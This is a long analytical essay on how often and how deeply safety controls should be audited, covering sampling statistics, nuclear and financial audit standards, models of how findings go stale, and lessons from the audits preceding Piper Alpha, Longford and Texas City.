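Some controls have to be far more reliable than an ordinary sample can show. Suppose a site wants evidence that its emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. For 95% confidence, the site would need about 30,000 demands without a failure, which would take 2,500 years if it needed the system once a month.

An auditor can get round this by testing the parts separately. If a gas detector and a fire watch each fail once in 100 times, independently, both will fail together once in 10,000. The auditor can test each for a 1% failure rate with 299 trials, many of which the site can stage. But the two may not be independent. The same contractor may have trained the fire watch and calibrated the detector, or the site may have cut both budgets in the same year. After the first few hundred trials, the auditor's time is probably better spent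 looking for causes that could disable both.

Sampling is less useful for controls that people use only a few times a year. If a site used a control 20 times last year and it failed once, an auditor who samples ten uses has a 50% chance of missing the failure. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need to test 19 of the 20, and might as well test them all. PCAOB similarly concludes that auditors have to examine everything when the cost of doing so and the consequences of a mistake do not justify accepting some uncertainty.

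Even an audit that examines every use of a process covers only past uses. If a process has been used twelve times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After only three uses without a failure, it could be as high as 63%. A frontier AI developer that releases three major models a year gives an auditor only three release approvals to examine in that year, so even a perfect record would be weak statistical evidence that the fourth approval will be sound.

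The auditor has to judge the quality of each of these decisions by finding out what information the decision-makers had, what was missing from it, and whether anyone objected. The auditor should also ask what result would have led them to refuse, because if nobody can name one, the approval may have been a formality. If the approval came with conditions, the auditor should check whether staff met those conditions before going ahead.

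The auditor can also give the file, as it stood on the day of the decision, to a qualified person who does not know what happened and ask whether they would approve. If they would not, the auditor has a reason to investigate even if the original approval did no harm, since a bad decision can turn out well. Disagreement doesn't prove a mistake, though, because two competent people may weigh the same evidence differently.

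Here too, the cause of a failure matters more than the number of failures. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether a failure came from carelessness, misunderstanding or intent. If one of four approvals lacks a signature because a manager was ill, appointing a deputy may fix the problem. If someone backdated the signature, the auditor has reason to doubt the other three approvals.

### Rules that raise testing with risk

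PCAOB's standards on evidence and on controls both require financial auditors to gather more evidence as risk rises. For a control, PCAOB defines this risk as the chance that the control doesn't work, together with the chance that a serious weakness would result. The factors that affect it include a history of errors, changes in the volume of work or in key staff, the complexity of the control, and how much judgement it takes. All of these would apply to a new permit officer working through the site's first major shutdown in five years.

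The PCAOB sets no minimum sample size. Its examples of tolerable failure rates are 5% or less if the auditor relies mainly on the sample, and 10% or more if there is other evidence. It suggests accepting a 5% to 10% risk of rating the control too favourably. At tolerable rates of 5% and 10%, that means testing between 22 and 59 cases and finding no failures. Auditors may use their judgement instead of statistics, but the sample should ordinarily be at least comparable in size to a well-designed statistical one. Amendments to the sampling and controls standards take effect on 15 December 2026, but they do not change the paragraphs that link evidence to risk.

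The PCAOB says auditors need not test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself the aim. This way of saving effort needs care outside finance, because on a hazardous site redundancy often is the aim. A second isolation valve is there because the first may leak, and an auditor who skips it as a duplicate may miss that the site has only one working valve.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets minimum numbers of checks for its inspectors. When equipment at a plant degrades, the operator has to decide whether it can still perform its safety function. Under NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors review at least 13 of these decisions a year at most sites with one reactor, 17 at those with two and 20 at those with three. They also review two equipment modifications per site. NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk*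 (2026) sets a minimum of 30 to 35 equipment tests a year at most sites.

Inspectors then use risk to choose which cases to review. NRC's *Reactor Safety* (2026) directs them to computer models of how accidents could develop. These models rank components by measures such as how much the risk would rise if the component failed. The ranking can change from day to day, because taking one pump out for maintenance makes the remaining pump more important. NRC also suggests choosing combinations of equipment that could affect more than one backup system in the same accident.

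The minimums are too small to support a statistical conclusion about a single site. If inspectors drew 17 decisions at random and 5% of all decisions were wrong, they would find no errors 42% of the time. Choosing decisions by risk should give inspectors a better chance of finding the errors that matter, but then they cannot project the results to the decisions they didn't check. A fixed minimum mainly guarantees that someone looks every year. It can also become the norm. In 2025, NRC told inspectors that they could complete a procedure with the minimum number of samples instead of the larger nominal number, according to its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

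### Depth against coverage

Critics of deep testing object that it reduces coverage. Few audit teams have spare people, so an extra week on the shutdown system means a week when nobody looks at contractors. NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) allows 175 to 210 hours per site every three years, and estimates 5 to 14 hours for a simple item and 30 to 45 for a complex one. The minimum of 175 hours is enough for 35 simple items at five hours each, or five complex ones at 35 hours each. One of its suggested plans allots 35 hours to each of four systems, 30 to a modification and five to a quick check.

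Whether a broad or a deep audit finds more depends on how concentrated the risk is. Suppose an internal auditor has 200 hours to test 20 controls. Ten hours on each would find 30% of the serious weaknesses. Forty hours on each of five would find 90% of the serious weaknesses in those five and none in the rest. If all 20 controls carry equal risk, the broad audit does better, finding 30% of the serious weaknesses while the deep audit finds 22.5%. If the five carry 80% of the risk, the deep audit finds weaknesses that account for 72% of the risk, while the broad audit still finds 30%. The two are equal when the five carry a third of the risk.

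In practice, auditors rarely know these percentages, and the case for testing in depth depends on how well they know where the risk lies. If they don't know this well, a broad first look is safer. Managers of the other 15 controls will also notice if auditors never visit, so it makes sense to reserve some hours for testing a control chosen at random.

NRC has had to make this choice more than once. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atta Agency, NRC*, it kept total inspection hours constant in an earlier review, so it had to remove an hour for every hour it added. In March 2026 it approved changes that reduce the total. According to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, these changes, together with others made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, cut baseline inspection hours by 38%. A typical site with two reactors started at 2,012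 hours a year, so about 1,250 would remain.

NRC staff chose to keep every area of inspection but reduce the effort within them, moving some of it towards higher-risk areas. They noted that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that reactors now shut down unexpectedly about half as often as in the early 2000s. Those trends are good evidence that the plants have become safer, but weaker evidence that they need less inspection, since the improvement happened under the old programme and inspection may have contributed to it. Because the list of areas has not changed, someone who checks only which areas are covered will not notice that inspectors now gather less evidence in some of them.

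NRC instead narrowed the coverage of one inspection. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, by Obadina and Siwy, reports that the team examining how plants find and fix their own problems shrinks from four people to two, and its scope from four areas to one.

Most auditors combine broad checks with deep reviews. At most sites, NRC's *Equipment Alignment* (2026) requires at least eight partial checks a year of whether valves and switches are in the right position, and one check of a complete system. NRC also encourages inspectors to take a "vertical slice" once or twice a year, following one important system through its maintenance, testing and repairs to see how these work together. For engineering inspections, it advises team leaders to consider topics that nobody has reviewed recently at the site, so that deep reviews add up to broader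 coverage over several cycles. This rotation suits a plant that changes slowly, because some topics may wait many years for a review.

Auditors can also save their time for the tests that need it. PCAOB lets them use the work of a company's internal auditors if those people are competent and objective. The riskier the control, the less auditors can rely on that work. PCAOB also suggests running a test on every item when software can do so reliably. A computer can compare all 2,000 welding permits with the door log overnight, so the auditor doesn't need to sample them for that question. The auditor can then spend the week in the field, finding out what the officers do after they go through the door.

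## How quickly do audit findings go out of date?

Auditors usually return sooner to riskier processes. Gomez and colleagues report that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Risk is a sensible basis for these intervals, but judging whether they are short enough also requires knowing how often the process changes. A finding about a dangerous process can stay accurate for years if nobody alters the process, while one about a fairly harmless process may be wrong within a month if the process changes.

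### A model of ageing findings

A material change is one large enough that people can no longer rely on an earlier audit conclusion without new evidence. Suppose such changes reach a process at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ a year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The probability that none has happened *t* years after the audit is:

probability that the finding still holds = e^(−λt)

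With four changes a year, half of all findings are out of date after about nine weeks, and only 2% last a full year.

A board relies on a finding throughout the audit cycle, so the average over the cycle is more useful than the figure for any one day. For a cycle of *T* years, it is:

average share of time that the finding holds = (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

| Material changes | Audit every three years | Every year | Every quarter | Every month |
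|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 86% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |
| One a year | 32% | 63% | 88% | 96% |
| Four a year | 8% | 25% | 63% | 85% |
| Twelve a year | 3% | 8% | 32% | 63% |

The result depends only on λT, the expected number of changes per audit cycle. When it is one, findings hold 63% of the time. To reach 90% for a process that changes four times a year, the auditor would have to return about every 20 days.

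Computer scientists have used the same model for stored copies of web pages, which go stale when somebody edits the original. According to the survey *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019), most research on how often pages change assumes a Poisson process. *Information Freshness in Cache Updating Systems* (2020) gives the averaging formula above for copies renewed at fixed intervals. For copies renewed at random times, on average *c* times a year, the share is c ÷ (c + λ). At four changes a year, surprise audits averaging one a year would therefore keep findings current 20% of the time, compared with 25% for annual audits on a fixed date. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of visits that a site cannot prepare for.

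Findings begin to go out of date when the auditor gathers the evidence, but the board doesn't see them until the report is written. With quarterly audits and four material changes a year, the latest report would describe the current process 63% of the time if it were issued immediately. A two-month delay cuts that to 32%. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe, which give only limited assurance, take six to eight weeks. At the same rate of change, there is roughly a 40% chance of a material change before a seven-week review ends.

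### When extra audits stop being worth it

More frequent audits also take more time from the people who run the process, since each one involves interviews, document requests and follow-up. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) treats the refresh interval for web content as a balance between the resources each refresh uses and a penalty that builds up as the content ages.

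In a simple example, an audit costs £100,000, and relying on out-of-date findings costs the company £1 million a year in extra risk. With four material changes a year, a finding stays current for three months on average, so a new audit is worth up to £250,000, and the interval with the lowest total cost is about four months. With twelve changes a year, a finding stays current for one month on average, and a new audit is worth at most £83,000, so auditing at any interval costs more than it is worth. The company would then need a cheaper way of testing, or would have to change the process less often.

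This calculation undervalues audits in one respect, because it ignores the faults that managers fix as a result. A repaired gas detector, for example, keeps working after the report's other findings are out of date.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives every material change equal weight and applies a single rate to every finding. In practice, a finding about who may sign a permit might stay valid for years, while one about the permit software might stay valid for only weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing each safety claim at a pace that matches how quickly what it depends on changes, which in the model means giving each finding its own λ.

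Changes also tend to come in bursts. If the four changes in a year arrive together, in one reorganisation at an unpredictable time, yearly audits are current 63% of the time instead of 25%. But the reorganisation may be more dangerous than four separate changes, because staff have to learn several new things at once. If the changes instead fall on fixed dates, one each quarter, an auditor can keep the findings current almost all the time by testing straight after each change. Knowing when changes will happen can therefore help an auditor more than a larger budget.

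Some changes make a process safer, so a finding can also be too pessimistic. A company that has fixed a serious weakness may want an auditor to confirm the fix before the next full audit. In finance, the PCAOB has a separate standard, *AS 6115*, for reports on whether a previously reported weakness still exists. The model counts an overly pessimistic finding as out of date, but relying on one is less dangerous than relying on a favourable finding that no longer holds.

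A finding can also go out of date when the process hasn't changed. As one condition for reusing old evidence, *ISA (UK) 330* (2025), a standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, has auditors consider whether the *lack* of a change in a control creates a risk because circumstances have changed. Gomez and colleagues give an example from AI. In August 2025, the developer Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the attackers left most of the work to the AI. An audit of safeguards built for the earlier kind of attack would have needed revisiting, even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

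The rate of change is also uncertain. Suppose a site's records show eight material changes in the past two years. The best estimate is four a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 7.9, so findings from yearly audits could be current anywhere from 13% to 48% of the time. If staff made some changes without recording them, the records understate the rate. The model is precise enough to show that a three-year cycle is far too long for this site, but not to choose between audits every three months and every four.

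### The rule for dormant equipment

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that sits idle until an emergency. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it seizes, nobody will know until someone tests it or the plant needs it. As HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains, the chance of such a hidden failure grows until a test reveals it and someone makes the repair. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the usual rule, taken from the 2001 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems:

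average unavailability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The rule divides by two because a failure is equally likely at any moment between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. A valve that has 0.02 dangerous failures a year and is tested yearly is unavailable 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1%, of the time.

HSE limits the rule to small probabilities and to equipment that the plant needs no more than once a year, and assumes that repairs are quick. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) sets out formulas from the standard's 2010 edition that include the repair time as well as half the interval.

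The rule closely approximates the ageing model when λT is small. For a yearly audit of a process that changes four times a year, the rule gives an impossible 200% for the share of time that findings are out of date, while the full formula gives 75%. To match the valve's 1%, the auditor would have to return about every two days.

HSE also gives an example in which the plant tests only part of a valve's function. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant can test it fully only at a shutdown every four years, which makes it unavailable 3.2% of the time. Staff can also move the valve part of the way every three months without stopping the plant. This reveals a solenoid that will not vent or a valve that sticks open, but not a valve that fails to close completely. The extra test cuts unavailability to 1.5%, but running it every hour would cut it only to 1.4%, because nearly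 all the remaining unavailability comes from failures that the partial test cannot detect. HSE warns that the figures are purely illustrative, but the same limit applies to audits. If an auditor checks the permit register every month but visits live jobs every three years, only the findings about the register stay up to date.

Engineers can use such a simple rule because they can often estimate the failure rate, for example from a manufacturer's records of thousands of valves of the same model. Board decisions do not cause a valve to seize, and a good test and repair return it to roughly its original condition.

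Past change records are a much weaker guide to how an organisation's processes will change next year than past failures are to when a valve will fail. There aren't a thousand identical copies of the organisation to observe, as there may be of a valve. Managers decide when to change a process, and they may do so more often when a competitor launches a product or the budget falls. An audit also doesn't restore the process to the state it was in after the previous audit.

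Even equipment figures become doubtful when the equipment changes. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) argues that data from an old system often represent a new one poorly because they do not reflect changes in its design, use and surroundings. It adds that uncertainty about the effect of the change often outweighs the information in the old data.

### Samples that span several versions

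A change can also weaken an audit that is still under way. The 59 clean cases that support a 5% limit on the failure rate must all come from the same process. Suppose an auditor draws them evenly from a year in which the site changed its permit procedure three times, so only 15 come from the current version. At 95% confidence, the limit for that version is about 18%:

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 0.18

The report may still include "59 permits tested, no failures", which is true, but the board can learn little from it about the procedure crews follow now. The FRC has auditors consider each control separately if the organisation used substantially different ones during the period. The PCAOB lets an auditor giving an opinion as of a certain date ignore controls the company has already replaced, provided the new ones have run long enough to test.

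A version of a procedure may be replaced before an auditor can collect a full sample of 59 cases. A site that does 20 welding jobs a month needs about three months to produce that many. If the procedure changes at random four times a year on average, the chance of three months passing without a change is only 37%, so the auditor would never obtain the full sample for most versions.

The 44 older permits may still count for something. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a strict rule for self-driving vehicles: tests support a reliability claim only if engineers ran them on the same version of the software. But it also accepts that a statistical model may provide some confidence in a new version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues developed such a model in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). As they note, engineers have long used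 the failure history of old machines to assess new ones, but this is harder to do with software.

Old evidence may add little even when statistical methods allow its use. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle moves to new operating conditions, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions count as about 120 in the new ones. If the same ratio applied to permits, which nobody has shown, the 44 old permits would count as about five new ones, and the limit would fall from 18% to 14%. The vehicle example also relies on a prior belief, justified by adverse scenarios being rarer in the new conditions (9% instead of 14%). *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) similarly describes methods that assume the change is an improvement.

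In a safety audit, that assumption would usually come from the managers who made the change, so I would not give it much weight without separate evidence. It may be better to introduce the change in stages. The same 2026 paper describes a method for vehicles called "confidence bootstrapping", in which engineers start with limited use and expand it as they gather evidence that it is safe. A site could likewise use a new permit procedure in one unit until it had enough cases without problems to justify extending it.

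### How auditors cover the gap

Financial auditors often test controls before the end of the year and then have to update the results, which the PCAOB calls roll-forward testing. Suppose an auditor tests a site's permits in September for a report on the position at 31 December. The amount of further work needed to cover the last three months depends on the risk, the strength of the September evidence, the length of the gap, and the possibility of significant changes. The auditor might read the change records and test another 15 permits from November and December.

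The PCAOB says that asking managers may be enough alone when the risk is low. The FRC is stricter about evidence from a previous year's audit and requires auditors to combine questions with observation or inspection. If a relevant change has occurred, they must test the control again. Otherwise, they must test it at least every third audit, or in every audit if it addresses a significant risk. A control that could prevent a fatal explosion would surely address a significant risk and so need testing in every audit.

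PCAOB also covers the short gap between the conclusion date and the report date. The auditor asks about changes and reads any new reports from internal auditors or regulators. If a later event has a material effect, the auditor describes it in the report. After publication, PCAOB focuses on conditions that already existed on the report date, so the next audit would cover a change made the following week.

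#### Automated controls

An auditor can sometimes rely on an older test of a fully automated control, because software isn't subject to human lapses. The PCAOB, which calls this benchmarking, requires the auditor to verify that the control has not changed since the last test and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. AS 2201 sets no fixed interval for retesting. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally considered appropriate, and also advises retesting after significant configuration changes.

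A control counts as unchanged only if its settings are unchanged too. For example, permit software might refuse to issue a welding permit when the gas reading is above a limit. If someone has raised that limit in a settings table since the audit, the control no longer works as the auditor found it, even if the program itself is identical. PCAOB gives a similar example of a program that calculates interest from a table of rates.

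Auditors have more to check with AI systems. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the model's weights, instructions, filters, document retrieval and routing as parts of the assessed configuration. It recommends that any claim about reliability include the version, the conditions of use and the changes that call for reassessment. A company that relies on another firm's model to screen dangerous requests might not know when some of these components have changed.

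#### Period reports and bridge letters

Companies also depend on controls that suppliers run. A supplier can hire an auditor to report on its controls over a period, often a year, and give the report to its customers. The PCAOB accepts the report as evidence that the controls operated effectively only if it includes tests of the controls, the results and the auditor's opinion. The report doesn't cover changes made after the period ends. If significant time has passed since then, the PCAOB has the customer's auditor ask about changes in the supplier's staff, contracts and data, and if necessary visit the supplier or have the supplier's auditor do more tests.

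Many suppliers instead offer a bridge letter, in which their managers refer to the last report and declare that nothing significant has changed since. *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods*, an article by Foster-Key and Behl from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, gives the example of a letter covering the three months after a report on the year to 30 September 2025. They stress that the auditor neither tests nor signs the letter. No formal limit applies to the period a letter can cover, but they say that auditors generally would not want to rely on one for more than three months. They also say that suppliers should not use one after significant changes to their controls.

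Asking managers to sign a statement that nothing material has changed takes little effort and is reasonable for a process that rarely changes. If a process averages one material change every ten years, the chance of a change in any three months is about 2%. At four changes a year, the chance is 63%, so managers usually couldn't honestly sign. In such cases, Foster-Key and Behl recommend issuing an interim audit report or holding the next audit earlier.

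*What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters*, by the American audit firm Linford & Co, says that once an audit report is out, management knows for certain whether controls have materially changed, but the auditor no longer does. Managers know about the changes they approved, but they may not know about others, such as the night shift no longer using the second gas meter.

### A change-list test

An average rate cannot show whether a particular finding still holds. For that, the auditor can compare the finding with what has changed since:

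1. List every change since the auditor gathered the evidence, including changes in staff, suppliers, software, workload and outside threats.
2. For each audit conclusion, write down the evidence behind it and the conditions under which the auditor collected it.
3. Mark each change that touches that evidence or those conditions.
4. Withdraw or retest the conclusions affected, and keep the others.

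For a permit audit in January, the list might look like this by August:

| Change since the audit | Evidence it touches | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic permits replace paper | The sampled signatures and register | Withdraws the conclusion on permit checks and tests the new system |
| A new contractor does the welding | Visits to the old contractor's fire watch | Retests the fire watch |
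| Night work doubles | A sample with only three night permits | Limits the conclusion to day shifts until a night sample is ready |
| The permit form gets a new logo | None | Keeps the conclusion |

The FRC draws the same distinction in finance. An auditor can probably still rely on last year's evidence if a computer system can now produce an additional report, but needs new evidence if the system now calculates the figures differently.

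The test is quick only if the auditor recorded the evidence for each conclusion at the time. Software engineers can partly automate it if they have an assurance case, which is a structured argument linking safety claims to evidence. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) presents a formal method that finds which parts of the argument engineers can reuse after a change, checks which claims the evidence still supports, and traces how any loss of support affects the main claim. But the method assumes that some claims do not depend on the system, so it never flags them. An auditor might wrongly treat "permit officers are competent" as one of these claims, although new software can undermine it even when the officers are the same people.

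Small changes can also add up. A site might cut two minutes from its twenty-minute check five times in a year. Each cut looks minor compared with the previous version, but together they halve the check. The auditor should therefore compare the current process with the version they tested, not with the one just before the latest change.

### Who decides that a change is material?

The managers who make a change usually know the most about it, but they have reasons to call it minor, because a material change may mean a new audit, a delayed launch or the loss of a favourable report. They can also divide one large change into several small ones, none of which seems to need a test. They may do either honestly, since people who have worked on an improvement for months tend to believe in it.

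Some AI developers make this judgement for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to update its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". The review goes to the company's own governance bodies. The evaluation scored the framework 10% for involving external auditors, noting that it mentioned outside expertise only tentatively and did not mention independent review.

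Letting auditors alone decide which changes require a retest creates other problems. An outside firm that charges for each retest has a reason to find changes material, and any auditor may retest too much to avoid blame for missing something. If every change triggers weeks of work, staff may stop recording changes or put off urgent repairs. A site that finds a faulty gas alarm should fix it at once, even though the fix makes an audit conclusion out of date.

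It therefore helps to agree on the triggers before anyone wants to make a particular change. The audit report could state that its conclusion on site checks lapses if the site changes the permit software, replaces more than a third of the officers or doubles the number of night jobs. Managers could still make these changes, but could no longer cite the conclusion. For changes that nobody foresaw, someone outside the team responsible should decide whether the conclusion still holds, and should treat it as lapsed when in doubt. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors to decline to give an opinion when they learn of a later event and cannot determine its effect on the controls.

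The auditor should also check the changes that managers called minor. Suppose a site recorded four material changes last year and 200 minor ones. If the auditor reviews 22 of the minor ones at random and all of them really were minor, the auditor can be about 90% confident that managers mislabelled fewer than 10%. But that could still mean almost 20 mislabelled changes, nearly five times the number reported as material. With so few records, the auditor would do better to read all 200 descriptions and look into any change that affects the evidence.

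## What did major accidents reveal about the audits that preceded them?

After a major accident, investigators usually read the earlier audits to find out what the auditors saw and what managers knew, as they did in the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform, the Longford gas plant and the Texas City refinery. In each case, someone had examined the site or its safety system within about a year of the disaster, so outdated findings were rarely the main problem. Some reviewers had looked at too little, and others had described serious faults that managers left in place.

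### Piper Alpha, 1988

Piper Alpha was a North Sea platform that produced oil and, from 1978, also exported gas. Explosions and fires destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises the findings of the public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen. A maintenance crew had removed a relief valve from the pipework of a spare pump and loosely fitted a blank cover. When the pump in use failed that night, the operators most likely started the spare. They knew about a permit for repairing the spare pump, but not about a separate permit for its valve. Light hydrocarbons leaked from the cover and ignited.

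*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that staff kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade instead of by location. Even an operator who went to check might not have found the two permits together.

Offshore companies audited their platforms at the time. *Safety Auditing in the Offshore Industry* (Wallace, 1990) describes technical audits of equipment about every five years and annual audits of the safety programme. But on Piper Alpha, managers relied on the lead safety operator to monitor the permit system. He reported no problems, and they took this as evidence that the system worked and did not check it independently. Cullen found that permits often lacked signatures or gas test results, and that operations staff often closed them without visiting the job.

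Government inspectors visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, at most five weeks before the explosion. Although the second inspection was recent, Cullen considered the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). He had allowed for their being based on samples, and he partly blamed understaffing and poor guidance.

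More compliance testing would have solved only part of the problem. Cullen asked whether the permit procedure was adequate, whether people complied with it, whether they had enough training, and whether anyone monitored it. Macleod and Richardson report that the answer to all four questions was no. Because the procedure itself was inadequate, a crew that followed it perfectly could still have missed a related permit.

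The timing of audits may also have mattered. In an account published by the National Academies, a survivor named Rae recalls that the platform usually shut down for three to six weeks in summer while crews tested the relief valves. In 1988 the operator, Occidental, kept producing. If he is right, an audit of the same work in an earlier summer would have described a safer procedure. Operators had also reconfigured the gas plant three days before the accident.

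A different audit had found one of the dangers years earlier. When divers were in the water, the crew switched the fire pumps to manual so that a sudden start could not suck a diver towards the intake. In 1983, auditors recommended ending this practice. According to Macleod and Richardson, diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, whereas other platforms switched to manual only when divers were close to the intakes. After the explosion, smoke and fire kept everyone from reaching the pumps.

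Nobody had acted on the 1983 finding, so it was still accurate five years later. But acting on it might not have saved the platform, because tests in May 1988 had shown that about half the sprinkler heads were blocked in the module where the fires were most severe.

Occidental also had a warning from an accident on the platform in September 1987. A rigger died after a night shift improvised a lifting job without an additional permit and without information from the day shift. The Chemical Engineer reports that the company's board of inquiry did not examine the quality of the handover between maintenance leaders, and that the changes it prompted had no lasting effect.

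### Esso Longford, 1998

Esso's plant at Longford supplied most of the natural gas used in the Australian state of Victoria. On 25 September 1998, the flow of warm oil through a heat exchanger stopped, and the steel became so cold that it turned brittle. When workers restarted the flow, the exchanger cracked and released gas, which caught fire. Two people died, eight were hurt, and much of the state had no gas for about two weeks.

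About six months before the Longford accident, a team from the Exxon group, which owned Esso, had assessed Esso's safety management system favourably. Esso's managing director cited this assessment at the Royal Commission into the accident. The commission's report, by Dawson and Brooks (1999), and the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's book *Lessons from Longford* (2000) both contrast the assessment with a hazard study that Esso never carried out.

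In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, temperature or pressure departed from the design. Esso had done this for the two newer gas plants at Longford. It had also planned a study of the oldest, Gas Plant 1, where the exchanger broke, but kept putting it off. "Less flow" and "lower temperature" are standard prompts, so a competent team would probably have discussed what would happen if the warm oil stopped flowing.

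The assessment's main failure was therefore incomplete coverage. Assessors can confirm that a company has a good procedure for hazard studies without asking which of its plants have never had a study. Hopkins argues that auditors should look actively for bad news, and that senior managers should be suspicious of a report that contains none. Esso's own plans listed the missing study, so an assessor could have found the gap just by comparing the list of plants with the list of completed studies.

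### BP Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit and overfilled one of its towers. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that 15 people died and 180 were injured, most of whom did not need to be near the unit during the restart.

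Staff from BP's other sites audited the refinery's process safety in 2001 and March 2004, as part of the compliance audits that OSHA requires every three years. In 2001 they reported that the refinery had changed units without the required hazard review, that some operating procedures were out of date, and that 9% of the recommendations from hazard studies were still open, some from as early as 1993. In 2004 they found that refinery staff were still making changes before completing the review, and that 20% of open action items were overdue. Calculations were missing for many relief valves, a problem known at the refinery for about ten years.

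Other internal reviewers were blunter. A September 2003 audit of health, safety and environmental management found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. It also described a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had but did not raise the budget to match the risks. In March 2004, BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 such audits from across the company. They reported widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules, and weaknesses in leadership and accountability at 28 business units.

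#### What the audits missed

After the explosion, BP appointed a panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker to review all five of its American refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) concluded that BP did not have an effective system of process safety audits. The panel based its findings on conditions in 2006 and was not asked to find the cause of the accident.

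The panel that reviewed BP's US refineries after the 2005 Texas City explosion doubted that audit teams as small as BP's could review a whole refinery thoroughly in the usual week. BP required auditors to have ten years' experience, but did not require experience in auditing, and gave them no formal training. The panel's consultants thought that auditors at three refineries had classed some rule violations only as suggestions for improvement. At Whiting and Toledo, the consultants found problems that had existed during an earlier audit but that the auditors had not reported.

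The panel's main concern was that auditors checked whether each refinery had the management systems the law required, but apparently not whether those systems made the refinery safe enough. Almost all the auditors were BP employees, which helped good ideas spread between sites but meant that most auditors shared the company's view of what was normal.

Investigators differ on how much of actual practice the auditors saw. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says the 2001 and 2004 audits focused mainly on management systems, and BP's own investigators took a similar view. But according to Baker and colleagues, BP's audit teams historically spent 60% to 70% of their time checking compliance in the field. Both accounts may be right, because the 60% to 70% figure covers all five refineries, and the auditors spent most of their time talking to staff and contractors, which provides weaker evidence than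 testing what those people do.

The audits also had gaps in coverage. Auditors looked at some aspects of the unit that exploded, but no finding from either year specifically mentioned that unit. On the day of the accident, the tower's level gauge showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, a separate alarm failed, and the glass for viewing the level was dirty. The Safety Board found no record of work on the gauge in the previous five years. The refinery had also left the tower's instruments off its list of critical equipment, so an auditor who sampled from that list would have missed them.

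Some of the danger arose after the last audit. In January and February 2005, the refinery placed nine trailers for contractors near the unit without the required hazard review. Auditors in March 2004 could not have seen the trailers, but they had already reported the underlying problem, which was that staff were bypassing the review process.

#### What happened to the findings

After an audit, the refinery manager received the report and had wide discretion over how to respond. Each refinery set its own deadlines and decided when an action was complete. No one independent checked this work until the next audit, typically three years later. The panel found several cases in which a refinery had closed an action without finishing it or correcting the underlying cause. The same types of finding recurred in consecutive audits at four of the five refineries, including Texas City.

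Little of this reached senior managers. The executive responsible for safety and technology across BP's refining business did not receive or review the process safety audit reports for the five American refineries. Staff combined other safety information as they passed it up, which hid problems at individual sites. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised progress on safety in the refining and marketing business but, according to the Safety Board, did not mention the three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

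The refinery responded to the 2003 audit with a compliance programme that focused largely on workers' behaviour, although the auditors had mainly criticised management. As their response to the poor condition of the equipment, managers pointed to measures in the 2005 budget, more than a year after the audit. Much of the extra money was for docks, utilities and storage tanks rather than the processing units. The site's leader was disappointed with the audit because many of the problems "have shown up before".

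#### The regulator's inspections

OSHA might have provided an outside check, but it rarely carried out the planned, comprehensive inspections that were supposed to be its main way of enforcing the process safety rules. These inspections combined document review, interviews and field observation. From 1995 to March 2005, the Safety Board counted nine by federal OSHA in the industries it had targeted, none of them at a refinery. State agencies carried out 48, including six at refineries. The targeted industries had about 2,800 sites, so at the combined federal and state rate, inspecting each site once would have taken about 500 years.

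OSHA made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, under a local programme not included in the count of nine. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals, or arose from inspections of other companies such as contractors. Inspectors made 106 unplanned comprehensive inspections across the targeted industries over the same period, but these were typically shorter and narrower.

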